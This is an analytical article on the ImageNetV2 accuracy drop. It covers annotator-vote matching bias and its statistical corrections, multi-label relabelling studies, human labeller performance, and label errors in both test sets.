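Among the team's own choices, the manual review was the most obvious possible cause of the drop in accuracy, because the team could have unknowingly favoured difficult pictures.

A ResNet's accuracy rose by about 4 points from the first saved version of the test set to the last. The network is ResNet-50 in the paper's text but ResNet-152 in the plot's caption. Without the review, the drop would have been about 17 points for ResNet-50 or 15 for ResNet-152.

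The team also ran all the models on the first version of the test set, before any review, and the scores again lay close to a straight line. The review therefore caused neither the drop nor the linear pattern. Some individual review decisions may have made the test set harder, but the others more than offset them.

This check starts from the first sample of 10,000 images, so it doesn't test how those images were selected. Before any review, the annotators' votes had determined which candidates were eligible and in what proportions. The same classifiers lost only about 3 percentage points on Threshold0.7, the version that required at least 70% of annotators to agree on each image.

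## Annotator agreement and the bias it introduced

Recht and colleagues ran their classifiers on all three versions of the new test set. The images in each version came from the same candidate pool, but a different rule was used to select ten images per class based on the workers' votes. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the original test set, in percentage points.

| Measure | TopImages | Threshold0.7 | MatchedFrequency |
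| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in top-1 accuracy | +2.1 | −3.2 | −11.8 |
| Change in top-5 accuracy | +1.8 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| Average selection frequency | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Top-1 accuracy is about 14 points lower on the hardest version of the new test set than on the easiest. The neural networks in the experiment span roughly the same range on the original test set, excluding AlexNet and the two networks built to match it. Top-5 accuracy varied more with the selection rule than with the network, by 10 points between versions and about 8 between networks.

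A classifier's score depends heavily on how strictly the images were filtered. Recht and colleagues conclude that even the best classifiers are still "highly sensitive to minutiae of the data cleaning process", and they conjecture that small variations in the human annotation caused the drop. They say they could have built a test set with even lower scores from correctly labelled Flickr images that, on average, more than half of the workers had selected.

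The TopImages result also shows that classifiers can reach their old scores on new photographs if the photographs are easy enough. It doesn't rule out overfitting, because easy images could hide the resulting loss of accuracy.

Across the three versions in the table, accuracy rises with selection frequency, so the votes seem to measure something that affects classifier accuracy. But interpolating between Threshold0.7 and TopImages suggests that a new test set would need an average selection frequency of about 0.90 to match the original accuracy, while the original test set averages only 0.71. Either the new images are hard in a way that the votes don't measure, or the same vote count means something different for new and old images. Engstrom and colleagues argue mainly for the second explanation.

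### Matching on a noisy reading

Researchers who repeat a study often have to make the new sample resemble the old one, a step Engstrom and colleagues call statistic matching. For example, if a drug trial tests a treatment for a disease of old age, a repeat of the trial needs patients similar in age to those in the original so that the results can be compared. In ImageNetV2, the matched statistic is selection frequency.

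An image's true selection frequency, s, is the share of all possible workers who would tick it. The team could only estimate s from the observed share, ŝ, among about ten workers. With ten workers, an image with s = 0.7 gets exactly seven votes only about 27% of the time, and its observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

These errors average out to zero over many images unless someone uses the votes to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and the coins in pile B are fair. Suppose you want to pick coins from pile B that match pile A, so you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 passes.

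The chosen coins have the same perfect record as those in pile A, but if you flip them again, they land heads half the time. You therefore need new flips to tell the two groups apart.

Pile A represents the original test set, and pile B represents the pool of Flickr candidates. Real images are less extreme than the coins, but the same thing happens whenever the pool contains more poor images than the original set. The pool very likely did, since the ImageNet team had already filtered its own candidates for quality.

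Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, makes the effect precise. For an image from source i (the original set or the pool), the probability of a true frequency s after seeing eight votes out of ten is

$$p_i(s \mid \hat{s} = 0.8) = \frac{p_i(s)\; p(\hat{s} = 0.8 \mid s)}{p_i(\hat{s} = 0.8)}$$

The factor p(ŝ = 0.8 | s) is the same for both sources because the workers don't know where an image comes from. But p_i(s), the distribution of true frequencies in source i, differs between the sources, so the same eight votes lead to different estimates of the true frequency.

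In an invented example with only two kinds of image, nine workers in ten would tick a good image and five in ten would tick a poor one. A good image then has a 19.4% chance of getting exactly eight votes out of ten, and a poor one has a 4.4% chance. Suppose 80% of the original images are good, but only 20% of the candidates. Of the original images with eight votes, about 95% are then good, and the average true frequency of the whole group is 0.88. Of the candidates with eight votes, only about 52% are good, and the group's average is 0.71. MatchedFrequency, which replaces one with the other, therefore gives the new test set worse images on average, even though the recorded frequencies match exactly.

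The 2019 study mixed old images in with the new ones to compare them fairly. The old images' average selection frequency (the share of annotators who accepted an image's label) was 0.71, which is an unbiased estimate because the 2018 votes weren't used to choose those images. The new images' average of 0.73 is too high because it comes from the same votes that were used to select them, and that selection favored images that had received more votes by chance.

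Engstrom and colleagues also considered a simpler error. The matching used only five bins, so within a bin the old images could have been near the top and the new ones near the bottom. They think this had little effect on average, since the observed averages of the two sets were so close.

### A model of the bias

The size of the bias depends on the number of votes and on how much the two sources differ. Engstrom and colleagues calculate it for a simplified case, modeling the true selection frequencies in each source with a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and its average is α/(α + β). The candidate pool follows Beta(α, β), and the original set follows Beta(α + 1, β), which gives slightly more weight to high frequencies. With α = β = 2, the average true selection frequency is 0.50 in the pool and 0.60 in the original set.

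The model replaces the draw from bins with a rule that accepts each candidate with a certain probability. For a candidate with k votes out of n, that probability is proportional to the share of original images with k votes divided by the share of candidates in the pool with k votes. For α = β = 2 and n = 10, this ratio is (k + 2)/7, so a candidate with ten votes is six times as likely to be accepted as one with none.

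If the team could see an image's true frequency s, the ratio would be 2s, so a candidate that nobody would ever tick would have no chance of being selected. With real votes, the image gets 10s votes on average, so its average ratio is (10s + 2)/7. The table shows both ratios, along with the ratio for 40 votes.

| True selection frequency | Correct weight | Weight with 10 votes | Weight with 40 votes |
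| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.57 | 1.73 |

With ten votes, the poorest images get in more than twice as often as they should, and the best ones not often enough. Multiplying these weights by the pool's own distribution gives the distribution of the new test set:

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{original}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{pool}}(s)$$

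The new test set is therefore a mixture of the intended distribution and the raw pool of unfiltered Flickr images. With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the intended distribution makes up 10/14 (71%) of the mixture and the raw pool 4/14 (29%). With 40 votes, the shares are 91% and 9%. With no votes, the formula gives the raw pool alone. As the number of votes grows, the raw pool's share approaches zero but never reaches it.

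In this example, the new set's true average is 0.57 instead of the intended 0.60. Its observed average is exactly 0.60, so a researcher who checks the match using the same ten votes won't detect the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues offer this model as an illustration, so its numbers aren't estimates for ImageNetV2. The raw share depends on the sum α + β, which measures how closely the images' selection rates cluster. If nearly all workers agreed on whether to select each image, the sum would be small and ten votes would be enough. If most images were borderline, the sum would be large and even 40 votes would leave a sizeable bias. The pool may also have differed from the original set by more than the one step in α that the model assumes.

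### Voting again with 40 workers

To test for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes on all the images in MatchedFrequency and on a subset of the original test set, with 40 workers per image. Each grid of 48 images contained ten old ones, ten new ones, 22 Flickr candidates and six from other classes as controls. The workers got the same instructions as in 2018.

To get better votes, the group raised the pay, shuffled the images and screened the workers, admitting only those whose earlier tasks had an approval rate above 95%. The screening probably mattered most. The group cites a study of Mechanical Turk in which about a third of unscreened workers failed a simple attention check, against 2.6% of screened ones. (One of the questions asked whether the worker had ever had a fatal heart attack.)

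| Average selection frequency | 2018 votes | New votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test set | 71% | 85.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 73% | 80.7% |

The new set's average went from 2 points above the original's to 4.5 points below it. Sampling error can't explain this, since the confidence intervals for the new averages are only ±0.1 points. Removing the votes of careless workers, about 10% of the total, barely changed the gap.

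Both averages are much higher than in 2018. One likely reason is the screening, and another is that the new grids contained more good images, which could have changed how workers judged the rest. Engstrom and colleagues argue that neither change should favour old images over new ones, which the workers again couldn't tell apart. That seems right, but it's still unclear whether the 2018 workers would have shown the same deficit.

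### Traces in the 2019 data

To answer that, the group ran three checks that don't depend on the new workers, using the votes that Recht and colleagues had published.

The first check varied the number of votes, because if ten were enough for a correct match, using five shouldn't change the result much. The group reweighted the candidate pool so that its observed selection frequencies matched those of the original test set, then measured how far accuracy on the reweighted pool fell below that on the original images. They later did the same with the new votes and the images of ImageNetV2. The table gives the remaining gap in percentage points.

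| Votes per image used for matching | Candidate pool, 2018 votes | ImageNetV2, new votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 7.3 |
| 40 | not available | 5.7 |

With the 2018 votes, the accuracy gap is about 12 points using ten votes per image and 14 using five. The gap was still shrinking at ten votes, so an eleventh might have reduced it further.

For the second check, the group split the votes on each candidate image, using five for matching and keeping the rest as a fresh measurement. The resulting test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71 on the votes used for matching, the same as the original images, but 0.69 on the votes set aside.

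For the third check, the group used four held-out votes per candidate image to remove every image that fewer than two of the four workers had selected. They then matched both the cleaned pool and the full pool to the original test set, using five other votes per image. Without bias, classifiers should score about the same on the two resulting test sets, because the matching is supposed to remove the difference between the pools. The average selection frequencies of the two test sets were within 0.2 points of each other, but classifiers scored about 3 points higher on the one from the cleaned pool.

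This third check is the most convincing because it ties the bias directly to accuracy. The second check shows a deficit of only 2 points, less than half the deficit in the new votes. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the average deficit is a poor measure of the accuracy loss. For example, if half of the 2018 workers had ticked nothing, the deficit would have shrunk by half even though the images were the same.

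They also point out that matching with ten votes narrowed the gap by 8.6 points in the 2018 data and 4.4 points in the new data, and they expect the full correction to be larger in the 2018 data too. This comparison is weak evidence because the candidate pool started much further from the original test set than ImageNetV2 did. The 2018 votes are consistent with a large correction, but ten votes per image are too few to measure it.

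### What part of the drop comes from the votes

To measure the effect on accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues imagine a third test distribution. It contains the images of ImageNetV2, reweighted so that their true selection frequencies are distributed like those of the original test set. They write it as D₂|s₁, and split the drop as follows, where A stands for accuracy, S₁ and S₂ for the old and new test sets, and D₂ for the distribution behind the new one:

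$$A_{S_1} - A_{S_2} = (A_{S_1} - A_{D_2|s_1}) + (A_{D_2|s_1} - A_{D_2}) + (A_{D_2} - A_{S_2})$$

The first bracket is the bias-corrected gap, the drop that remains between images of equal selection frequency. The second is the selection gap, which exists only because the new images have lower true selection frequencies. The third is sampling error. The group estimates this at no more than 0.1 points, which looks optimistic compared with the usual confidence interval of about one point for 10,000 images, but the error is small either way.

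Under the 2019 split, the selection gap is part of the distribution gap. The bias-corrected gap contains the rest of the distribution gap and all of the adaptivity gap. The correction can therefore reduce how much of the accuracy drop overfitting could explain, but it can't separate overfitting from the effects of other differences between the images.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 75% of images that nine in ten workers would tick and 45% of images that six in ten would tick. If the new test set contains equal numbers of both, the classifier scores 60%. If the original test set contains them in a ratio of four to one, reweighting the new images to match gives 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69%. If the classifier scored 72% on the original test set, its 12-point drop consists of a 9-point selection gap (69 − 60) and a 3-point bias-corrected gap (72 − 69).

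In reality, the true frequencies are unknown, and the general formula needs them in two places:

$$A_{D_2|s_1} = \int_0^1 P(\text{correct} \mid s)\; p_1(s)\, ds$$

P(correct | s) is the classifier's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and p₁(s) measures how common that frequency is in the original test set. The group estimated this quantity in three ways for more than 100 published networks with original accuracies between 63% and 85%.

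**The naive estimate** uses the observed frequencies from the 40 new votes in place of the true ones. It groups images by how many of their 40 votes were positive, then averages the classifier's accuracy on the new images across groups, weighting each group by its share of the original images. This raises accuracy on the new images by 6.0 points on average and leaves a gap of 5.7 points. But the estimate still matches statistics on noisy votes, with 40 of them instead of ten, so it still has the bias it is meant to remove and most likely corrects too little.

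The jackknife, a standard statistical method, estimates the remaining bias from the data. The group left out one vote at a time and measured how much the result changed. If the adjusted accuracy is 68.0% with 40 votes and averages 67.974% with 39, removing one vote lowers it by 0.026 points. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of votes, the remaining bias is 39 times as large, or about one point, and the corrected accuracy is 69%. On the real data, the jackknife reduces the gap from 5.7 to 4.6 points. When the group plotted the estimates against 1/n, the points lay on a nearly straight line with a slight upward bend, so the jackknife probably undercorrects slightly as well.

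The parametric model is designed to avoid the bias from the start. The group assumed that the true frequencies in each test set follow a mixture of three beta distributions, and that the votes on an image are independent draws with probability s. They then searched for the mixture that made the observed vote counts most likely. They fitted a smooth curve for P(correct | s), allowing for the noise in the votes, and computed the integral. This leaves a gap of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

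| Estimate | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the 11.7-point drop explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 | none |
| Naive, 40 votes | 5.7 | 51% |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | 61% |
| Parametric model | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 69% |

Later papers quote the last figure, sometimes wrongly. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) gives the unexplained part as 3.6% of the accuracy gap, but it is 3.6 percentage points, or about 30% of the gap.

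The correction also changes the slope of the line relating old and new scores. For this set of networks, the uncorrected slope is 1.13 ± 0.05, close to the 1.11 of the 2019 study, and the parametric correction lowers it to 1.01 ± 0.09. The scores still lie close to a straight line, but after the correction a 10-point gain on the original images corresponds to a gain of about 10 points on the new ones, instead of about 11.

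The correction is therefore larger for weak networks than for strong ones. For two networks 20 points apart on the original test set, the change in slope makes the corrections differ by about 2.4 points. The new interval for the slope runs from 0.92 to 1.10, so the slope is no longer evidence against overfitting, though it isn't evidence for it either.

### How far to trust the correction

The bias seems well established. It follows mathematically when the candidate pool is worse than the original set, and it appears in both the new and the old votes. The size of the correction is less certain because estimates of it differ.

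The naive estimate needs the fewest assumptions, and it already removes half of the drop. Getting from 5.7 to 3.6 points requires inferring how the true frequencies are distributed in more detail than the vote counts show. In the fitted model, a much larger share of the images have true frequencies close to 1 than the raw counts suggest. Forty votes are too few to measure such frequencies precisely. An image with a true frequency of 0.97 gets all 40 votes about 30% of the time, which makes it look the same as an image with a frequency of 1. So the final estimate depends partly on the shape of the curves that the group chose.

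To test how much the choice of curves matters, Engstrom and colleagues changed the model. They got similar results with more than four times as many parameters and with fewer votes per image. The jackknife makes different assumptions, and its estimate differs by one point. These checks make a large error from the choice of curves unlikely, but the ± 1.5 covers only the random part of the uncertainty.

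All three estimates also leave out differences between workers, some of whom tick more readily than others whatever the image. In 2018, the same ten or so workers judged a whole grid, so a generous group would have raised the selection frequency of every candidate on it. The matching would then have favoured candidates that happened to be judged by generous workers. The group expects that modelling this further source of noise would explain more of the drop.

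Another unmodelled effect comes from the years between the two experiments. The workers who filtered the original images may have had slightly different standards from those of 2018, perhaps a stricter idea of what counts as a "nail". The old images passed the first group's filter and were then judged by the second group's standards during matching, while the new images only had to satisfy the second group. An image that passes two somewhat different tests is on average clearer than one that passes a single test, so classifiers should do better on the old images even if the votes match perfectly. Engstrom and colleagues call this task shift bias, and see no way to correct for it without knowing more about both experiments.

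Both effects would shrink the unexplained part below 3.6 points. Effects that would enlarge it seem less likely. However, the new votes all come from one group of screened workers in a single week, and nobody has shown that another crowd would rank the same images the same way.

### Explaining the drop or renaming it

One could object that the correction only restates the finding. Recht and colleagues had already written that classifiers fail to generalize to slightly "harder" images. Engstrom and colleagues show that the new images are harder, as measured by annotator votes, and that classifiers do worse on them for that reason.

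They agree on a good deal, but the correction settles a question that the 2019 study left open. There, accuracy dropped between test sets that workers had judged equally clear, which made it look as if classifiers depended on some subtle property that people don't notice. If the workers would in fact have judged the sets differently, most of the drop can be explained without such a property. In the drug trial, this would be like finding out that the patients in the second trial were older than their records showed. The drug would still work less well in older patients, but the second trial would no longer cast doubt on the result of the first.

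The correction doesn't explain why images with fewer votes are harder for classifiers. A selection frequency summarizes workers' choices without describing the image. Recht and colleagues had suggested some possible causes, such as the size of the object, an unusual pose, or filters that turn a photograph black-and-white or sepia. Reweighting by votes adjusts for all of these, to the extent that they also made workers less likely to select an image, but it doesn't identify any of them.

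Three of ImageNetV2's four authors, with colleagues, answered the correction in a short reply. They would like models to be as robust as human labellers even if selection frequency explains the drop. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, still treats the new test set as a natural change in the data that good classifiers should withstand, on the grounds that people have checked the labels in both test sets, so an ideal classifier should do about equally well on both. The acknowledgements thank Engstrom for conversations, but the main text doesn't discuss the bias.

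As evidence, Taori and colleagues cite *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which found that each of five trained human labellers was as accurate on the new images as on the old, to within one point, while every classifier lost accuracy. That paper appeared at the same conference as the one by Engstrom and colleagues, so it wasn't a reply to their correction.

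If a person can do equally well on both sets, then images with lower selection frequency are harder for classifiers and for workers who click quickly, but not for people who look carefully. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the 8 points removed by the correction as an artefact. A classifier in use will be given many photographs that only seven in ten workers would select, and the 2019 scores measure how well it does on them.

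The 2019 study tested whether classifiers stay accurate on new images of the same kind, but the workers' judgements indicate that ImageNetV2 contains too many images of a different kind. The corrected drop of roughly 4 to 6 points is therefore a better answer than the original comparison. The uncorrected scores are still relevant to whether classifiers are as robust as people, and the human results suggest that classifiers are not.

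Later papers have mostly accepted both findings. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with ImageNetV2, attributes the shift to subtle differences in how the two datasets were built. That explanation fits a flaw in the matching as well as any other cause. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) repeats the figure of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. It also cites an evaluation that accounted for the models' uncertainty about their predictions and found a smaller drop than first reported.

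To explain the remaining points, both Anzaku et al. and *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* look at how many correct labels an image has, which selection frequency doesn't capture.

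## Images with several correct labels, and how people score

One photograph in the original test set shows a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground and a picket fence behind them. All five are ImageNet classes. The official label is "picket fence", so top-1 accuracy counts a classifier's answer of "gown" as wrong, even though there is a gown in the picture.

Shankar and colleagues found images that have several correct labels because the classes overlap. ImageNet has a class "tusker" for any animal with visible tusks, so a photograph of an African elephant with tusks fits two classes. Other images are unclear. For example, a stretch of water may be a lake or a sea, and ImageNet has both "lakeshore" and "seashore". Kisel and colleagues describe what may be the most extreme case, an image labeled "computer mouse" that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including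 a keyboard, a monitor, a desk and a printer.

Top-5 accuracy counts most of these answers as correct, but it is too lenient on other images. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a classifier that can't tell them apart can list all five and be marked right on every turtle image. Multi-label accuracy avoids both problems by giving each image a set of correct labels and counting the classifier's first guess as right if it is in the set.

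### When extra labels affect the drop

Extra labels lower top-1 scores on both test sets, so they explain part of the drop only if they cost more points on the new one. Let m be the share of images with more than one correct label, and q the share of those images on which a classifier's first guess is correct but differs from the official label. Leaving aside images whose official label is wrong, top-1 accuracy is then m × q lower than multi-label accuracy, and extra labels contribute this much to the drop:

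$$m_{\text{new}}\, q_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}}\, q_{\text{old}}$$

Suppose that 30% of the images in each test set have several correct labels, and that a classifier gives a correct but unofficial label for a third of them. It loses 10 points of accuracy on each set, so the drop between the sets is the same as if every image had one label. If the share in the new set were 48%, the classifier would lose 16 points there, and 6 points of the drop would come from the scoring. Finding out whether the share of such images, or the rate at which the classifier gives unofficial labels for them, differs between the sets requires relabeling both in the same way.

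### One relabelling for both test sets

Shankar and colleagues did this for 40,683 images, 20,000 from the original test set and the rest from the three versions of ImageNetV2. They collected the first guesses of 72 classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, which gave 182,597 distinct pairs of image and guess, about four and a half per image. Three of the researchers then spent three months marking each guess as correct or incorrect. Objects that none of the 72 classifiers named got no label, but this doesn't distort the scores of those classifiers.

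In this first round, 18.2% of the original images had more than one correct label, and those images had 2.3 correct labels on average. Multi-label accuracy on the original images was typically 8.9 points above top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points below top-5 accuracy. Ranking the models by multi-label accuracy instead of top-1 accuracy hardly changed their order, because the two are almost perfectly correlated.

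In a smaller sample of 1,000 images from each test set, 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones had several correct labels, according to Anzaku et al., who take the figures from the supplement to the 2020 paper. The new set seems to have more such images, but the 4.4-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way, so it is only just distinguishable from zero.

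With multi-label scoring, every model still lost accuracy on the new images, but by 5 to 8 points instead of the 11 to 14 points lost in top-1 accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 8.4 points, compared with 12.8 in the 2019 study. That reduction is larger than the extra labels alone would suggest. On the original images, multi-label scoring raises ResNet-50's accuracy by about 8 points, which is 27% of the 30.0% of images with several labels. If the same 27% applied to the new images, the additional 4.4% of images with several labels would account for only about 1.2 points of the drop.

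The rest of the reduction may arise because the official label on the new images more often refers to something in the background, which would raise q, or is more often wrong. It could also be due to chance, because ResNet-50's multi-label drop was measured on 1,000 images per set and is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. The 12.8-point figure comes from the full test sets.

Subtracting this reduction from the 3.6 points that Engstrom and colleagues could not explain after correcting for annotators' votes would double-count part of the effect. An image whose labelled object is in the background probably gets fewer votes and also has several correct labels, so the two corrections overlap.

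### Five people take the test

Shankar and colleagues also measured how well people do, using five of themselves, identified only as A to E, as test subjects. The five trained on some of the original images that they had not relabelled, and on none from ImageNetV2. They practised more on groups that people confuse, such as terriers and monkeys. They also wrote a guide to 431 classes and asked a judge of dog competitions for help with the breeds.

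The test mixed 1,000 images from each set, spread evenly over the classes. Each person labelled all 2,000 images over four weeks and could consult the guide and 100 training images per class. The median time was 26 seconds per image and 36 hours for the whole task, though a single image could take up to 40 minutes.

Afterwards the group reviewed the human answers in the same way as the models' guesses, mixing in random guesses by models so that reviewers wouldn't know whose answer they were judging. The review changed the labels of about a third of the images. This is probably why 30.0% of the images in this sample have several labels, compared with 18.2% in the first round. It suggests that this share depends a good deal on how thoroughly people look.

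The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent and drops in percentage points. "Fast images" are the 756 original and 714 new images that the five people typically labelled within a minute.

| | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Drop, object classes | Drop, fast images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
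| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Because of rounding, some drops differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two scores. AdvProp is an EfficientNet, a later design of convolutional network, and FixRes is a large network first trained on a billion Instagram photographs. Both were among the best models of early 2020.

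The five people lost half a point of accuracy on average, and the three models lost 6.5 points. Each person's drop is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so a small human loss is possible, but all five would have to have been lucky on the same images for their true loss to be as large as the models'.

People's apparent robustness doesn't seem to come from high scores leaving little room to fall. Person A did worse than both AdvProp and FixRes on the original images but better than both on the new ones.

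The labellers' familiarity with the test images could also have affected their scores. All five co-wrote the 2020 paper, and four of its six authors built ImageNetV2, so at least three labellers helped build the test set they were measured on. Persons A, B and C had also seen every test image during the relabelling, but then stayed away from the data for about six months. Persons D and E had never seen the test images, and their drops of 0.9 and 0.7 points are about the same as the others', so familiarity probably mattered little.

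People and models fail on different images. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got another 27 wrong, and 19 of those show objects such as a cup or a nail. On the 590 object classes, where people don't need to know dog breeds, the best person scored 99.1% on the original images and 99.8% on the new ones. FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1%.

Part of the models' loss comes from images that take people longer to label. People labelled fewer of the new images quickly, and the models' drops are 1 to 2 points smaller on the images labelled quickly than on all images (last column of the table). But the models still lost 3.6 to 7.2 points on photographs that a person can label within a minute and almost always correctly.

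### A study in which the drop nearly disappears

The 2020 relabelling covered only part of ImageNetV2's main version in depth. Anzaku et al. later relabelled all 10,000 images. EVA-02, a strong classifier, proposed 20 labels for each image, and two annotators ticked the ones that applied. A more experienced annotator reviewed the 6,425 images where the two disagreed on any label or left out the official one. After this review, 47.9% of the images had at least two labels, 50.8% had one, and 1.3% had none.

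The same group at Ghent University then used these labels to look for the cause of the drop. In *Re-assessing ImageNet* (2024), later retitled *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues tested 315 published classifiers on both sets. For the original images they used ReaL (Reassessed Labels), a 2020 relabelling by Lucas Beyer and colleagues in which only about 16% of the images have more than one label.

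In the May 2025 version of their paper, Anzaku and colleagues report that top-1 accuracy falls by 6 to 14 points from the old set to the new one. When any valid label counts as correct, the drop is 0 to 11 points, and 78 of the 315 models lose less than 1 point. They conclude that a main reason for the reported loss of accuracy is that more images have several labels in the new set (48%) than in the old one (16%).

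If those two shares are comparable, this is a much bigger effect than the one in the 2020 study, but the shares come from different labelling procedures. For ReaL, six models proposed labels, and non-expert annotators looked only at the images on which the models disagreed. If all six models gave the same answer, the image presumably kept that one label, even if it also showed other objects. Beyer and colleagues also left out the 3,163 images on which the annotators disagreed. For ImageNetV2, annotators looked at every image and considered 20 labels for each one.

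Accepting another label for an image can raise a classifier's score but never lower it. Anzaku and colleagues scored images with one to five accepted labels. Among these, the new set averages 1.8 labels per image and the old set 1.2, so a classifier has more ways to be right on the new images. Some of this difference comes from more searching for labels in the new images, rather than from more objects in them.

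The choice of EVA-02 may also have helped. Annotators saw its top label for every new image, and similar classifiers would tend to rank the same labels highest. For the old images, a label counted only if the six earlier models had suggested it.

Anzaku and colleagues also compared images with the same number of labels. Accuracy was similar on the two sets, with a higher median on ImageNetV2 for images with more than two labels. This comparison has the same problem. An ImageNetV2 image that still has one label after two people have checked 20 suggestions is probably a clear picture of one thing, whereas many single-label images in ReaL would presumably get a second label from the same check.

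### What ReImageNet adds

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, a relabelling of all 50,000 images in the original set that shows how large this effect can be. The researchers trained seven annotators and gave them groups of related classes, such as kinds of terrier. For each group, the annotators first looked through the pictures and wrote down what each class actually contained. They then drew a box around each object, using 20 suggestions from a model that matches pictures with text.

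At first, annotators were told to label every visible object. They kept finding things a few dozen pixels in size, such as a sock on a distant passer-by, so the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The group then limited the labels to objects that stand out at first glance. Even so, 33.3% of the images have several labels, more than twice ReaL's share.

| Labelling | Images labelled | Original test set, several labels | ImageNetV2, several labels |
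| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReaL | 46,837 | 15.9% | |
| Shankar and colleagues, first round | 20,000 original images | 18.2% | |
| Shankar and colleagues, sample | 1,000 per set | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | |
| Anzaku et al. | 10,000 | | 47.9% |

The 16% figure is therefore probably far too low to compare with 48%. Replacing it with 33% cuts the difference between the sets from 32 points to about 15. The 33% and 48% figures still come from different procedures, though somewhat more similar ones, since both showed annotators 20 suggestions per image. The only row with figures in both columns shows a difference of 4.4 points.

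These differences also affect the accuracy scores. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 on the original images, first with the label sets from several earlier projects and then with ReImageNet's labels. The third project in the table produced *From ImageNet to Image Classification*.

| Earlier label set | Images | EVA-02, earlier labels (%) | EVA-02, ReImageNet labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
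| ReaL | 46,837 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 9,684 | 84.7 | 91.0 |

The last column hardly varies, so the three groups of images are about equally hard for EVA-02. But its accuracy under the earlier labels ranges from 84.7% to 96.3%, a spread of almost 12 points, which is about as large as the drop that the label counts are supposed to explain. A study that uses one label set for the old images and another for the new ones could shrink or enlarge a drop by several points even if the images did not differ.

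This weakens the Ghent group's result considerably, but their basic point, that top-1 accuracy exaggerates the drop, holds. The 2020 relabelling shows this with a single procedure. The 5-to-8-point drop that remains in that study is a better estimate than the range of 0 to 11, even though it comes from far fewer images. Someone could settle the matter by putting ImageNetV2 through ReImageNet's procedure and scoring the 315 models again.

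### A formula that doesn't match its scores

Anzaku and colleagues propose another measure, average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA), on which the gap between the old and new sets also narrows. They let a classifier make as many guesses as an image has labels, compute accuracy separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, and average the results. This tests whether a classifier can find all the objects in a picture instead of just one.

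However, the formula in the paper can't produce the reported scores. For each image, it calculates the share of all 1,000 classes on which the guesses and labels agree, including the hundreds that are neither guessed nor present. If an image has one label and the classifier guesses wrongly, the classifier is mistaken about two classes, the one it named and the one it missed, and still scores 99.8%. With nine labels and nine wrong guesses, it is mistaken about 18 classes and scores 98.2%.

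By this formula, every classifier would score above 98% on images with up to nine labels. But the paper reports ASMA scores of 67 to 75 for its ten best models on artificial images made by pasting two to nine objects onto a black background. Those scores must come from a different formula, most likely the share of an image's labels that appear among the guesses. Until the definition is clear, the ASMA comparison is weak evidence about ImageNetV2.

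The paper also concludes that the models on average "perform equally well or even better" on ImageNetV2, but its results show drops of between 0 and 11 points, which don't support that.

### Wrong labels in both sets

A classifier also loses points when the official label is wrong. As with extra labels, this affects the drop only if the two test sets differ in how often it happens.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong in the original set have risen as people have looked more closely. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels and crowd workers to check them, and estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* that at least 6% were wrong. Volkov and colleagues put the figure at about 12%. They counted about 1,900 images that show nothing from any ImageNet class, and about 4,150 more that show something from a class other than the labeled one. One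 image labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a very similar snake. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

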